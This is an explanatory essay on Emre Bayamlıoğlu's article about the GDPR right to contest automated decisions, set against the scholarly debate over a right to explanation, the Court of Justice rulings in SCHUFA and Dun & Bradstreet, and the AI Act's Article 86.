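# Emre Bayamlıoğlu's "The right to contest automated decisions under the GDPR"

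## Article 22 of the GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

*The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* is an article by legal scholar Emre Bayamlıoğlu about decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement, such as refusing them credit. The journal *Regulation & Governance* published it online in 2021 and in print in October 2022 (volume 16, issue 4, pages 1058 to 1078). Bayamlıoğlu was then at the Centre for IT & IP Law of KU Leuven in Belgium, and the work had earlier received funding from Tilburg University in the Netherlands.

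Scholars have long disputed whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, contains a "right to explanation", meaning a right to learn why a particular automated decision came out as it did. Bayamlıoğlu argues that the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision determines how much organisations must reveal about the systems they use to make such decisions. If that is correct, the dispute over a right to explanation is largely irrelevant.

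### The law as it applies to a refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. The bank's software calculates a score from her income, payment history and address, compares it with a cut-off and refuses her. No employee looks at the file. Under the GDPR, she is the data subject, the person the data is about. The bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

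Under Article 22(1) a person has the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. A refused loan does not change her legal status, but it easily counts as significant. The word "solely" causes more trouble, because a bank whose clerk clicks "confirm" on every refusal may claim that a human being decided. Bayamlıoğlu notes that controllers have long used this as a loophole. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, took the view in its 2017 draft guidelines that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome.

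Under the three exceptions in Article 22(2), a controller may make solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The bank would rely on the contract or on consent. Bayamlıoğlu points out that a general gain in efficiency does not make an automated decision necessary for a contract.

If the bank relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) obliges it to take "suitable measures" to protect the applicant's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. These must at least allow her to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, this minimum does not apply, but that law must lay down suitable safeguards. Article 22(4) further limits the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

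Three other articles govern what the bank must tell the applicant. Article 13 requires the bank to notify her when it collects data from her, Article 14 requires the same when it gets her data from somebody else, such as a credit bureau, and Article 15 lets her ask for information herself. All three use the same words to require the controller to disclose that solely automated decision-making exists and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for her. The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted that phrase in 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet case, so the scholars who disagreed about it in 2016 and 2017 had no ruling to rely on.

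Recital 71 lists almost the same safeguards as Article 22(3), but adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". A recital is a passage in the preamble of an EU law that guides interpretation but does not bind by itself. Much of the dispute is about how to interpret the absence of this right from the binding article.

The wording of Article 22 has not changed since 2016. The European Commission proposed changing it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but a first compromise draft in the Council of the EU appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the package was still heading into negotiations.

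### The little-used forerunner of 1995

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive restricted solely automated decisions before Article 22 did. Bayamlıoğlu relays the view that Article 15 itself originated in a French law of 1978. The Commission explained the reasons for the restriction in 1992, while the Directive was still a draft. It worried that human decision-makers would attach too much weight to software that looks objective and give up their own responsibility.

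Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive had little effect. Lee Bygrave described it in 2001 as "all dressed up but nowhere to go". Bayamlıoğlu, drawing on work by Isak Mendoza and Bygrave, calls it "mostly overlooked and underused" and describes compliance as a formality. In more than twenty years, nobody tested in the European courts how the right of access applied to automated decisions.

The GDPR kept most of the Directive's wording but changed some important details. The Directive named only one safeguard, an opportunity for people to put their point of view, and the GDPR added human intervention and the right to contest the decision. It also made explicit consent a ground for automated decisions, which arguably weakened the protection. Each member state had to turn the Directive into national law, but the GDPR applies directly and allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide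 revenue, whichever is greater. This gave companies that had ignored the old provision a reason to find out what the new one required.

### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told machine learning researchers that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. Their short legal argument relies on Articles 13 and 14, which require meaningful information about the logic involved. They argued that explaining a trained model's output means, at a minimum, showing how the inputs relate to the predictions. A loan applicant should be able to find out which features of her file play the largest role, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority.

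Goodman and Flaxman's best reason for wanting such a right is a simulation elsewhere in their paper. They generated artificial datasets of 500 people in which everybody, white or non-white, had the same 95% chance of repaying a loan. They then applied a cautious decision rule, which was to lend only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance of repayment was above 90%. Every white applicant got a loan, but no non-white applicant did when non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, because the smaller sample made the predictions about them less certain. Removing race from the data does not address this problem, and a refused applicant could check every entry in her file without finding a mistake. Because discrimination in such systems is complex, Goodman and Flaxman wanted explanations that people can understand.

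Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), replied that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a specific decision. They began by separating two things that a bank might explain. One is how the system works in general: the types of data it considers, the purpose of the score, the effect of a score on interest rates. The other is the specific decision, which means this applicant's score, the data that counted in her case and the weight that each item carried. They also separated explanations by timing. Before a decision the bank can normally explain only the system, since there is nothing else yet to explain. Afterwards it can explain both. (They allowed an exception for simple models that the bank discloses in full, where an applicant could in principle work out the result in advance.)

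Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi then considered where a right to the second kind of explanation might be found. Recital 71 describes such a right, but a recital cannot create one. The Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may help interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". Recitals serve to resolve ambiguities, and Wachter and colleagues saw none in the minimum safeguards listed in Article 22(3). They also argued that, in fairness to controllers, authorities should not fine a company for breaching a duty that no legislator has clearly laid down.

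The drafting history is the best evidence for those who deny that the GDPR creates a binding right to explanation. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting such a right in the binding article. In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states, suggested placing it in the recital instead. The final text follows the Council, and the choice looks deliberate.

Wachter and colleagues had a different reason for rejecting Articles 13 and 14 as sources of a right to explanation. Controllers give the notices required by these articles when they collect the data, or within a month if the data come from elsewhere, so normally before there is any decision to explain. That argument does not apply to Article 15, which the applicant can invoke after the refusal. For Article 15, they relied on how courts and member states had treated the right of access under the 1995 Directive, and concluded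 that this article also covers only the general functioning of the system. They called the result a limited "right to be informed".

They did not welcome this result, warning that the GDPR risked being "toothless" and proposing legislation to repair it. They also accepted that courts might one day read a duty to explain into the "suitable measures" of Article 22(3), a bigger concession than the paper's title suggests. The article sets only a minimum, "suitable" is a very open word, and a court looking for guidance on it could hardly avoid Recital 71.

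### The reply from "meaningful information"

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), thought that both sides had looked for the right in the wrong place. Goodman and Flaxman had first based their claim on Recital 71, then switched to Articles 13 and 14 without discussing the identical words in Article 15. In the abstract of their 2017 journal version, they also wrote that the law "may" create the right, instead of "will" as in the earlier text. Wachter and colleagues had found a right to one kind of explanation but published that finding under a title denying that any right to explanation existed. Selbst and Powles feared that the first company sued over these provisions would cite that title in its defence.

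Their position starts from the plain text. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of a decision, and this is a right to explanation whatever it is called. The information must be meaningful to the data subject, who is presumably not an engineer, and whether it is depends on what she can do with it. She should at least understand the refusal well enough to exercise her rights, for instance to contest the decision under Article 22(3) or to judge whether she has a discrimination claim. Bayamlıoğlu later gave the right to contest a larger role, treating it as the source of the duty to disclose.

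Selbst and Powles measured explanations by their use because valuing them for their own sake, as part of treating people as autonomous persons, would give too vague a standard. Nobody can say how much explanation autonomy requires, so that interest would tend to lose to a concrete one such as trade secrecy. They also wanted the test to stay flexible, because a fixed formula (say, "list the main factors") might rule out complex models that a controller could usefully explain in some other way. The translations gave their approach some support, since the French text has *informations utiles* (useful information), while the German adjective *aussagekräftig* is closer to "informative".

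Selbst and Powles also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model is generally deterministic, so the same input produces the same output. Anyone with a complete explanation of the bank's model and the applicant's data would therefore know why the bank refused her. This argument holds for complete explanations, but Selbst and Powles agreed with Wachter and colleagues that the GDPR does not require them, and a partial explanation can describe the system without explaining the decision. For example, the bank could send her a list of all the features in its model without their weights. She could check her data for errors but still not know why she was refused. Selbst and Powles considered such a list "not much of an explanation", but that is a judgement about what counts as meaningful, and it does not follow from the model's determinism.

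### Would an explanation help?

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation was worth fighting for. They took several well-known cases of algorithmic harm and asked what the GDPR would have done for the people affected. Often it would have done very little, because the decision had to be solely automated and significant, trade secrets could stand in the way, and people might not even know that a system had made a decision about them.

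Even a clear legal right would run into technical limits. Edwards and Veale distinguished explanations of a whole model from local explanations, which cover only the region around one person's case. They found local explanations more promising for someone like the loan applicant, though the quality suffers when a decision depends on many variables. They also saw promise in training a second, simpler model to imitate the original without access to its internals, since this might let the developer avoid disclosing protected details.

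Edwards and Veale's most serious objection is that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while algorithmic harm typically comes from the way a system classifies whole groups of people. Goodman and Flaxman's simulated lender illustrates this problem and weakens the case for explanation as a remedy. The pattern in the lender's approvals appears only when someone compares groups, which an applicant cannot do with an explanation of her own refusal. Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive explanations that help them as little as the consent forms they already click through. They noted that the history of finance and credit shows that rights to transparency do not necessarily bring justice or an effective remedy.

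Edwards and Veale looked elsewhere in the GDPR and suggested that the rights to erase one's data and to move them to another provider might in some cases be at least as useful as an explanation. They put more hope in voluntary certification schemes and in controllers' duties to build privacy into systems from the start and to assess the risks of data processing in advance. Regulators and civil society organisations could then examine a whole system for accuracy and bias without waiting for individual complaints. Edwards and Veale acknowledged that the design duties, assessments and certificates give individuals no rights of their own. These measures may well lead the bank to build a fairer model, but the woman it has already refused would still need a way to challenge the refusal.

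## The argument that the right to contest comes first, and how EU law has since treated it

Article 22(3) gives a refused applicant the right to contest the decision, and Bayamlıoğlu builds his argument on the word "contest". Under the 1995 Directive, a bank could meet its duty to hear her point of view by reading a letter and filing it. He takes contesting to be more than objecting, because it gives the applicant a right of recourse. The bank must therefore at least consider the merits of her appeal and justify its decision. Lawyers call this kind of protection due process, meaning that whoever decides about a person must follow a procedure that lets her respond.

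If she knows only that her score was too low, she can say that she disagrees, but not what is wrong with the refusal. Bayamlıoğlu argues that in principle the bank must therefore explain the decision well enough for her to assess whether the reasons for it were legitimate and lawful. He notes that German law took a similar view long before the GDPR.

### Obligations of conduct and of result

To show how this duty differs from the duties to inform people in Articles 13 to 15, Bayamlıoğlu borrows a distinction from continental European contract law. Under an obligation of conduct, a person must make a reasonable effort but does not guarantee the outcome. A doctor who treats a patient with proper care has met her obligation even if the patient stays ill. Under an obligation of result, the person must achieve the outcome, so a courier who loses a parcel has generally broken the contract however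 hard he tried. Bayamlıoğlu compares informing, explaining and disclosing to obligations of conduct, and the right to contest to an obligation of result. The result owed to the applicant is a procedure in which somebody hears her objections and decides on them, not the loan itself.

On this view, a bank could send her a long and honest description of its model and still be in breach, if she could not use the description to challenge the refusal. The bank also could not excuse itself by saying that its software is too complicated for anybody to control. It would have to stop automating any decisions it could not make contestable. Bayamlıoğlu cites the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who argues that people build these systems for a purpose and must answer for how they behave, so a "best-effort" standard is too lenient.

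The contract law comparison is only an analogy. A lawyer for the bank might argue that Article 22(3) requires "suitable measures", which sounds more like an obligation of conduct than one of result. But the same sentence lists rights that the measures must include, and a right to contest would serve no purpose if nobody could use it to contest a decision.

Bayamlıoğlu concludes that Article 22 "subsumes" the right to explanation. Explaining a decision is one way to make it contestable, and a controller may need others, such as software that tests the model. He therefore suggests that the legislature left "an explanation of the decision" out of Article 22(3) to keep the choice of safeguards open. The drafting history shows that legislators made a choice but not why, and Bayamlıoğlu himself finds the preparatory documents unclear. His account of the omission is a guess, since legislators who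 wanted to lighten the burden on companies would have left out the same words.

### His disagreement with Wachter and colleagues

Wachter and colleagues noted in 2017 that Article 22(3) does not specify whether a person must ask for human intervention, state her view and contest the decision all at once, or may choose among these three safeguards. They thought it most sensible to treat each safeguard as separately enforceable.

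If the applicant can contest the refusal without involving a human, the bank could correct her data and run the software again, and she could then contest the new result too. But if an employee has to make the new decision, it is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not cover it.

Of the three safeguards, Bayamlıoğlu regards the right to contest as the "backbone" and the other two as support for it. He objects that commentators usually treat all three as equal. A human reviewer gives the applicant somebody to appeal to, and by stating her view she can supply facts that the software did not take into account, such as an illness that explains two missed payments. But he accepts that people may want to state their view without challenging anything, for reasons of dignity or to give feedback, which comes close to saying that this safeguard has a purpose of its own.

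Bayamlıoğlu also objects to a remark by Wachter and colleagues about the "likelihood of success", replying that a poor chance of winning is no reason to ignore the right to contest. This is correct, but by his own account their point was that someone who has asked for a human reviewer or stated her view need not go on to challenge the decision, since a challenge may be costly and likely to fail. The two positions are compatible, because a person can decline to use a right without losing it.

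### How close he is to Selbst and Powles

Selbst and Powles, who also valued explanations for their usefulness, accepted the same hard consequence as Bayamlıoğlu, that if the law requires something a technology cannot provide, nobody may lawfully use that technology. He does not cite their paper, but he quotes a different one, by Selbst and Solon Barocas, that warns against treating explanation as an end in itself. He cites Edwards and Veale only on the side point that American and OECD privacy principles contain no comparable rule, and his article is not a reply to either pair.

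Bayamlıoğlu differs from Selbst and Powles on where the right to explanation comes from. They wrote that it "cannot be derived from Article 22 itself" and used that article only to support their reading of Articles 13 to 15. He argues that the rights in Articles 13 to 15 are effective only if they contribute to the due process rights in Article 22.

This would matter to an applicant who doesn't want to appeal to the bank. Selbst and Powles would still give her an explanation good enough to judge whether she could sue for discrimination. Bayamlıoğlu treats an explanation as a means of contesting the decision, so the bank may owe her less explanation if it can make the decision contestable in some other way.

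### Gaps in the argument

Bayamlıoğlu reads Article 22(3) as making human intervention the minimum remedy, and infers that controllers may use technical tools "other than or in addition to" it. This misreads the sentence, because the words "at least" come before the whole list and so make all three safeguards the minimum. He is right that controllers may use tools in addition to human intervention, since the list is not exhaustive, and a bank may well have to add software tools. But it cannot offer them in place of a human reviewer when the applicant asks for one.

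The wording also doesn't rank the right to contest above the other two, so he has to infer that ranking from the article's purpose. EU courts interpret laws by their purpose, but the result is less certain than he makes it sound.

A larger difficulty is that Article 22(3) guarantees no right to contest when a law authorises the automated decision, as it might for a tax office. Bayamlıoğlu acknowledges the gap and expects it to produce uneven standards. Citing Gianclaudio Malgieri's survey of national laws, he reports that some member states already treat the exception much like a blanket permission for public bodies. The gap is a problem for the claim that the right to contest determines how much controllers must reveal, because the tax office still owes people meaningful information under Articles 13 to 15, and that duty can hardly depend on a right they may not have.

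Article 22(3) also does not specify what would make a refusal wrong. Bayamlıoğlu thinks this is inevitable in a procedural rule and looks for the grounds in other fields, such as labour, consumer and insurance law. He slightly overstates the point, since the GDPR itself requires accurate data, and an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debts can object on that basis. But if her data are correct and the bank has set a high cut-off, she needs some other rule that the bank has broken, and there may not be one. The bank could hear her, give its reasons and refuse her again, and it would have met its obligation of result.

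Opponents of a right to explanation raised a more basic objection in 2018. They agreed that an explanation would help people contest decisions, but found no explicit link between the two in the GDPR. Articles 13 to 15 refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 and skip paragraph 3, which contains the right to contest. An earlier proposal had referred to the whole article, so the omission may be deliberate. On this view, a bank must let the applicant challenge a decision but need not supply her with arguments.

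Bayamlıoğlu does not discuss the missing reference to paragraph 3. His best authority for the link is the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, which do not bind the courts. According to the guidelines, people can challenge a decision only "if they fully understand how it has been made and on what basis".

### The Court of Justice on credit scores

The Court of Justice first had to decide who makes an automated decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, December 2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would have to give her an explanation, and it could not do so because the agency is the one that knows how the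 score was produced. Bayamlıoğlu mentions that Bygrave had suggested something similar in 2001, when he argued that a "decision" should include advice the recipient is likely to act on. The ruling brought many more cases under Article 22, including some in which a human formally makes the final decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered the duty to explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told her only that its method gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

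CK then tried to have the 2019 judgment enforced. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, turned her down on the ground that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing further. She challenged this before the Administrative Court of Vienna. That court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company had to give her at least:

- the personal data it had used to form each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
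- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (for example, the ages it treats alike).

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, for which she would need a list of the scores that Dun & Bradstreet had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She had good reason to be suspicious, because the score the company had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the phone company had turned her away as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

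The Court of Justice of the EU held that, for solely automated decisions, the "main purpose" of the right to information in Article 15(1)(h) is to enable people to express their point of view and contest the decision effectively. Those rights would not fully protect people who could not first understand the reasons for the decision. So, contrary to the 2018 objection, the right to information is linked to the right to contest, even though Article 15 does not mention Article 22(3).

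The Court then turned to Recital 71 and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". That right covers both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's own case, so on this point the Court's conclusion contradicts Wachter and colleagues.

CK was not entitled to everything on the expert's list. Dun & Bradstreet has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex the system, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Merely sending her a complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the Viennese court finds that the score Dun & Bradstreet sent her differs from the one that led to the refusal, the company also has to explain why. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed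 the result, for instance that she would have passed with a longer history at one address.

The Court ruled that a company cannot decide for itself what to withhold. If it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and determines how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because a member state cannot fix the outcome of a case-by-case assessment in advance. It left the dispute to the Viennese court, but its interpretation also binds other national courts facing a similar issue, as it noted in a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

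The judgment supports Bayamlıoğlu's central claim that the need to contest a decision shapes what a controller must disclose. It does not show that his article influenced anybody, because the Court cited its own case law, its Advocate General and the Working Party's guidelines, but no academic work. The Court also called contesting the main purpose of access in these cases, but people use the same right to correct or erase data, object to processing and claim compensation.

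In other respects the judgment fits his argument badly. He had called the dispute over a right to explanation mostly irrelevant, and the Court resolved it by holding that the right exists. It found the right in Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had, rather than Article 22(3). The Court was interpreting the right of access, so it did not say what must happen once somebody contests a decision. It left open who hears the challenge, whether the reply must give reasons, and whether a company that cannot offer a real hearing must stop automating, so the obligation of result still rests only on Bayamlıoğlu's reading.

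### What legislators have done since

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains an explicit right to explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so after *Dun & Bradstreet* it should matter most for decisions in which a human took part.

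Article 86 grants a right to an explanation but no right to contest. According to a recital, explanations are meant to help people exercise their rights, but those rights have to come from other provisions. Bayamlıoğlu thought it unwise to grant an explanation without a procedure for using it, as the legislature did here.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on fixed application dates for the duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system is used on them. Article 86 depends on the same category of systems, so a refused applicant may also have to wait until those dates to rely on it.

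The Commission's November 2025 proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR would have made it easier to automate decisions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, described it as a move away from a general ban on solely automated decisions, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) also objected to giving up a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal addressed the conditions for automating a decision rather than the safeguards in paragraph 3. But if more companies could rely on a contract to automate decisions, more people would need those safeguards.

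An early Council draft appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's account of that position mentions changes on sensitive data and AI training but none to Article 22. Parliament had not yet settled its own position, which it must do before negotiations on the final text can begin.

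## The information that contesting a decision requires

To contest a refusal, an applicant has to know what there is to dispute. Bayamlıoğlu approached this question in *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions* (2018) by comparing an automated decision to a legal one. A court establishes the facts, applies a norm to them and orders a legal effect, and a bank's software similarly takes in data about a person, applies a rule and refuses the loan. He set out the same model in a longer paper, *Contesting Automated Decisions* (2018), and used it again in the 2021 article.

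The comparison relies on a point Bayamlıoğlu takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, that facts alone do not give anybody a reason to act. Two missed payments lead to a refusal only if somebody has decided that people who miss two payments are too risky. Bayamlıoğlu thinks people can challenge such choices without reading computer code.

### Four things a person could dispute

The model begins with the data and features that the system relied on. A feature is a characteristic that the software uses to describe people, such as age or income. An applicant may object to a wrong entry in her file, to the choice of a feature or to what the system infers from it. In the 2018 chapter, Bayamlıoğlu imagines a health insurer that learns that somebody has searched for deep fryers, infers that he eats fried food and classes him as a risk. The inference could be wrong even if he did make the search.

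Next come the decision rules, which turn the system's findings into outcomes. In an example from the 2021 article, speech analysis software identifies Spanish voters who have a Catalan accent, and a campaign sends them messages in favour of Catalan independence. The software may be right about a voter's accent while the rule is wrong about her politics, in which case correcting her data would not help. (A political message will usually affect a voter too little for Article 22 to apply, so the example illustrates the model rather than the law.)

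The person also needs to know how the decision affects her in the context where it is used. Bayamlıoğlu points out that a credit score may determine whether an applicant gets a loan, its price and size, and how closely the lender monitors it. According to the 2018 chapter, she should also learn who else receives the result and why the system did not reach a different decision.

Finally, the person contesting a decision needs to know which actors are accountable. One company may have collected the data, another may have built the model, and a third may have chosen the decision rule. Bayamlıoğlu wants controllers to disclose the names of these companies and the contracts and organisational arrangements between them, because different companies are responsible for different mistakes.

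### An invented refusal

In an invented example, a woman asks a bank for 10,000 euros for one year at 8% interest. The bank's model uses her income, time at her current address, missed payments and the number of lenders she has recently applied to to estimate the probability that she will repay. The bank lends only if the estimate is at least 90%. Hers is 87%, so the software rejects her application.

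If the bank tells her which data it used, she can see that one of her two missed payments belongs to the previous tenant of her flat, and that the model treats her six recent applications as a sign of financial trouble, when she was only comparing interest rates. If the bank corrects the payment record but still counts the applications against her, the estimate rises to 89%, which is still below the cut-off.

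To go further, she needs the decision rule. The bank earns 800 euros if she repays, and loses an average of, say, 6,000 euros if she does not. At an 89% chance of repayment, its expected profit is 0.89 × 800 − 0.11 × 6,000 = 52 euros. It would break even at about 88.2%, so it is refusing a loan that would make money on average, because it wants a wider margin. It may be entitled to do that. But if it accepts an 85% chance from another group of customers, she may have a discrimination claim, and she cannot discover this without knowing the cut-offs.

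The bank also keeps her score for a year and uses it to set her overdraft limit. An estimate made for a 10,000-euro loan is weak evidence about a 300-euro overdraft, so she can dispute this use even if she accepts the refusal. She needs to know that the payment record came from a credit bureau, because if she complains only to the bank, the bureau may send the same mistake to the next lender.

In the 2018 chapter, Bayamlıoğlu also asks whether the data used to train the model are representative of the person being assessed, which a refused applicant could not check in her own file. Goodman and Flaxman's simulated lender had this problem because its data included too few non-white applicants. The 2021 article does not mention training data in its account of the four parts, which is a pity, since an applicant is unlikely to think of the question herself.

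### What notices and access requests can supply

Bayamlıoğlu uses the term first-layer transparency for information that a person can understand directly and gets through notices and access requests under Articles 13 to 15. He finds that these articles cover much of what his model requires.

Controllers must state the purposes of the processing and its legal basis. If they rely on their own "legitimate interests", they must say in their notices what those interests are. A person who knows what a controller is trying to achieve can infer the rules it probably applies. Many controllers describe their purposes as vaguely as they can, partly to keep their options open and partly to hide commercially valuable information. The Article 29 Working Party therefore rejected phrases such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" unless the controller explains them further.

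The duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved corresponds to the features and the decision rules. Bayamlıoğlu thinks this information should connect the data used with the outcome. He quotes a test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, under which the controller should present reasoning based on claims that could be false, and offer a way to dispute those claims and change the decision if they are. An explanation such as "you missed two payments" passes this test, unlike "your profile did not meet our criteria".

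A company can easily disclose the features its system uses but leave out the decision rule. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the expert's list of required information included the scoring formula but not the cut-off at which the phone company turned people away.

The duty to explain the "envisaged consequences" of a decision corresponds to its impact. For a credit score, Bayamlıoğlu would include how long the score remains valid, whether the lender will use it in later assessments and who else may see it.

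The GDPR's disclosure duties are least adequate for identifying the accountable actors. Bayamlıoğlu relies on the duty to disclose the recipients of personal data, or at least the categories of recipient. Article 14 also requires the bank to reveal where it got data that did not come from the applicant. But a software company that sold the bank a finished model may never have received the applicant's data, so neither duty clearly covers it.

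### Why disclosure often fails

A bank may be unable to explain its decision even if it wants to. Its model may contain so many interdependent rules that nobody can follow them, with each feature contributing only a little to the result. The model may also rely on patterns that make no sense to people. Bayamlıoğlu mentions recruitment software that could use an applicant's taste in music or the digits in her social media account name. She could understand that such a detail counted against her and still not know whether it was a valid reason.

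Some systems also adjust their rules continuously. By the time the applicant complains, the rule that led to her refusal may no longer exist, and the same application might now succeed. Such systems are an exception to Selbst and Powles's argument that a trained model always gives the same output for the same input.

Businesses also have reasons to keep a system secret even when it is simple enough to explain, including the fear that people will game it. Bayamlıoğlu distinguishes applicants who change their conduct from those who only manipulate the proxies a model uses. Someone who starts paying her bills on time because she has learned that it raises her score becomes a better borrower. Manipulating the proxies makes an applicant look safer without reducing the risk of lending to her, which makes the model less accurate. He concludes that the risk of gaming does not justify secrecy in general.

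Edwards and Veale go further and call the problem overstated. They doubt that anyone would change their characteristics to influence sentencing software that matters only after an arrest. A prisoner who takes a course to improve his chances of parole is gaming the system only if the course is useless. They also suspect that a system is too fragile for important decisions if it works only while its logic stays secret, because people with money and power may already have worked out that logic.

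The other reason for secrecy is competition. Bayamlıoğlu notes that among intellectual property rights, only trade secrets can fully justify withholding information. Copyright, patents and database rights restrict copying and use, so they matter more when somebody wants to test a system by copying or reverse-engineering it. In practice, companies mostly protect their systems by keeping them on their own computers, and some add contract terms that forbid testing.

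Recital 63 of the GDPR protects trade secrets, but this protection should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". Bayamlıoğlu's article offers little guidance on where to draw the line, and Gikay (2025), in *Trade secrecy in automated decisions*, still describes secrecy as a widely recognised obstacle to transparency. At least since a 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, companies have been unable to decide for themselves what to withhold.

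### What second-layer transparency adds

Bayamlıoğlu argues that Article 22 still binds the controller when disclosure fails, and that the controller must then make its decisions contestable by other means. He calls these means second-layer transparency. They include design choices, institutional oversight and software that tests the system.

Article 25 is the legal basis for the design choices, because it obliges controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. Bayamlıoğlu reads this duty as covering the right to contest, and adds that the bank cannot shift it to the company that supplied its software. The bank could limit the number of features, choose a model that people can follow, such as a decision tree, or penalise complexity during training. It could also require the model to be monotonic, so that raising a given input can only push the result in one direction.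 For example, if a higher income can only help, an applicant whose income the bank has understated knows that the mistake cannot have worked in her favour.

Developers often object that simpler models are less accurate. Bayamlıoğlu doubts that this is generally true, because a model with too many features may learn accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold for new cases. But he accepts that some human behaviour is too complicated for a simple model, and Article 25's requirements depend on technical feasibility and cost. A bank could therefore comply with Article 25 and still have a model that nobody can understand.

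For such models he turns to records and outside supervision. The bank could keep a log of the data, the rules and the state of the model at the time of each decision. A reviewer could then go back to the version that refused the applicant, which would solve much of the problem with systems that keep changing. Under Article 42 the bank could also apply for certification, which might require it to show an examiner its source code and test results. Certification is voluntary, but Article 35 requires a risk assessment before any high-risk processing, and the Working Party applied this requirement to all decisions covered by Article 22.

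Bayamlıoğlu also suggests that a public body could inspect systems and challenge decisions on behalf of the people affected. Such a body could see trade secrets without publishing them. He questions whether existing data protection authorities have the powers and staff for this, and mentions proposals for specialised agencies.

Much of this, including the logs, overlaps with Edwards and Veale's 2017 recommendations, which were more specific about the risks. They described data protection authorities as often critically underfunded and short of technical expertise, and warned that assessments and certificates might produce more paperwork and little change. Companies had relied on private seals under Safe Harbor, an EU–US data transfer agreement, for years before it collapsed. Unlike Edwards and Veale, Bayamlıoğlu wants these measures mainly to make individual complaints work.

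The remaining tools are software tests. An examiner can test the whole model by building a simpler imitation of it, or test a single decision by changing one feature at a time, keeping the others constant, and watching the result. In the invented case, removing one missed payment raises the estimate from 87% to 89%, which shows the applicant how much that entry lowered it.

Bayamlıoğlu wants tests of both single decisions and the whole model, because the reasons for one decision may not apply to another. A test of the woman's refusal might show that her six applications lowered her estimate by three points. Only a test of the whole model could show whether they would have lowered an older or richer applicant's estimate by as much. Recital 71 and the Working Party's guidelines support such general audits. He finds less support for software that contests single decisions, and for that he relies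 mainly on his reading of Article 22(3).

Edwards and Veale raise a difficulty for both kinds of test. An explanation that simplifies a model tends to leave out unusual cases, and people with unusual circumstances may be the most likely to receive a decision that seems wrong to them. The explanation could then be least accurate for those who ask for one. At the time of writing, Edwards and Veale knew of no empirical research on whether this happens.

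### Four ways to regulate a system

Bayamlıoğlu ends by sketching four options for regulators:

- prohibit solely automated decisions where people cannot contest them in a way they understand and the benefits do not justify the risks
- permit them subject to design and procedural requirements, software tests or a combination of these
- permit them subject only to black-box testing, which examines a system's outputs without access to its internals
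- permit them subject only to first-layer duties, where notices and access requests already tell people enough.

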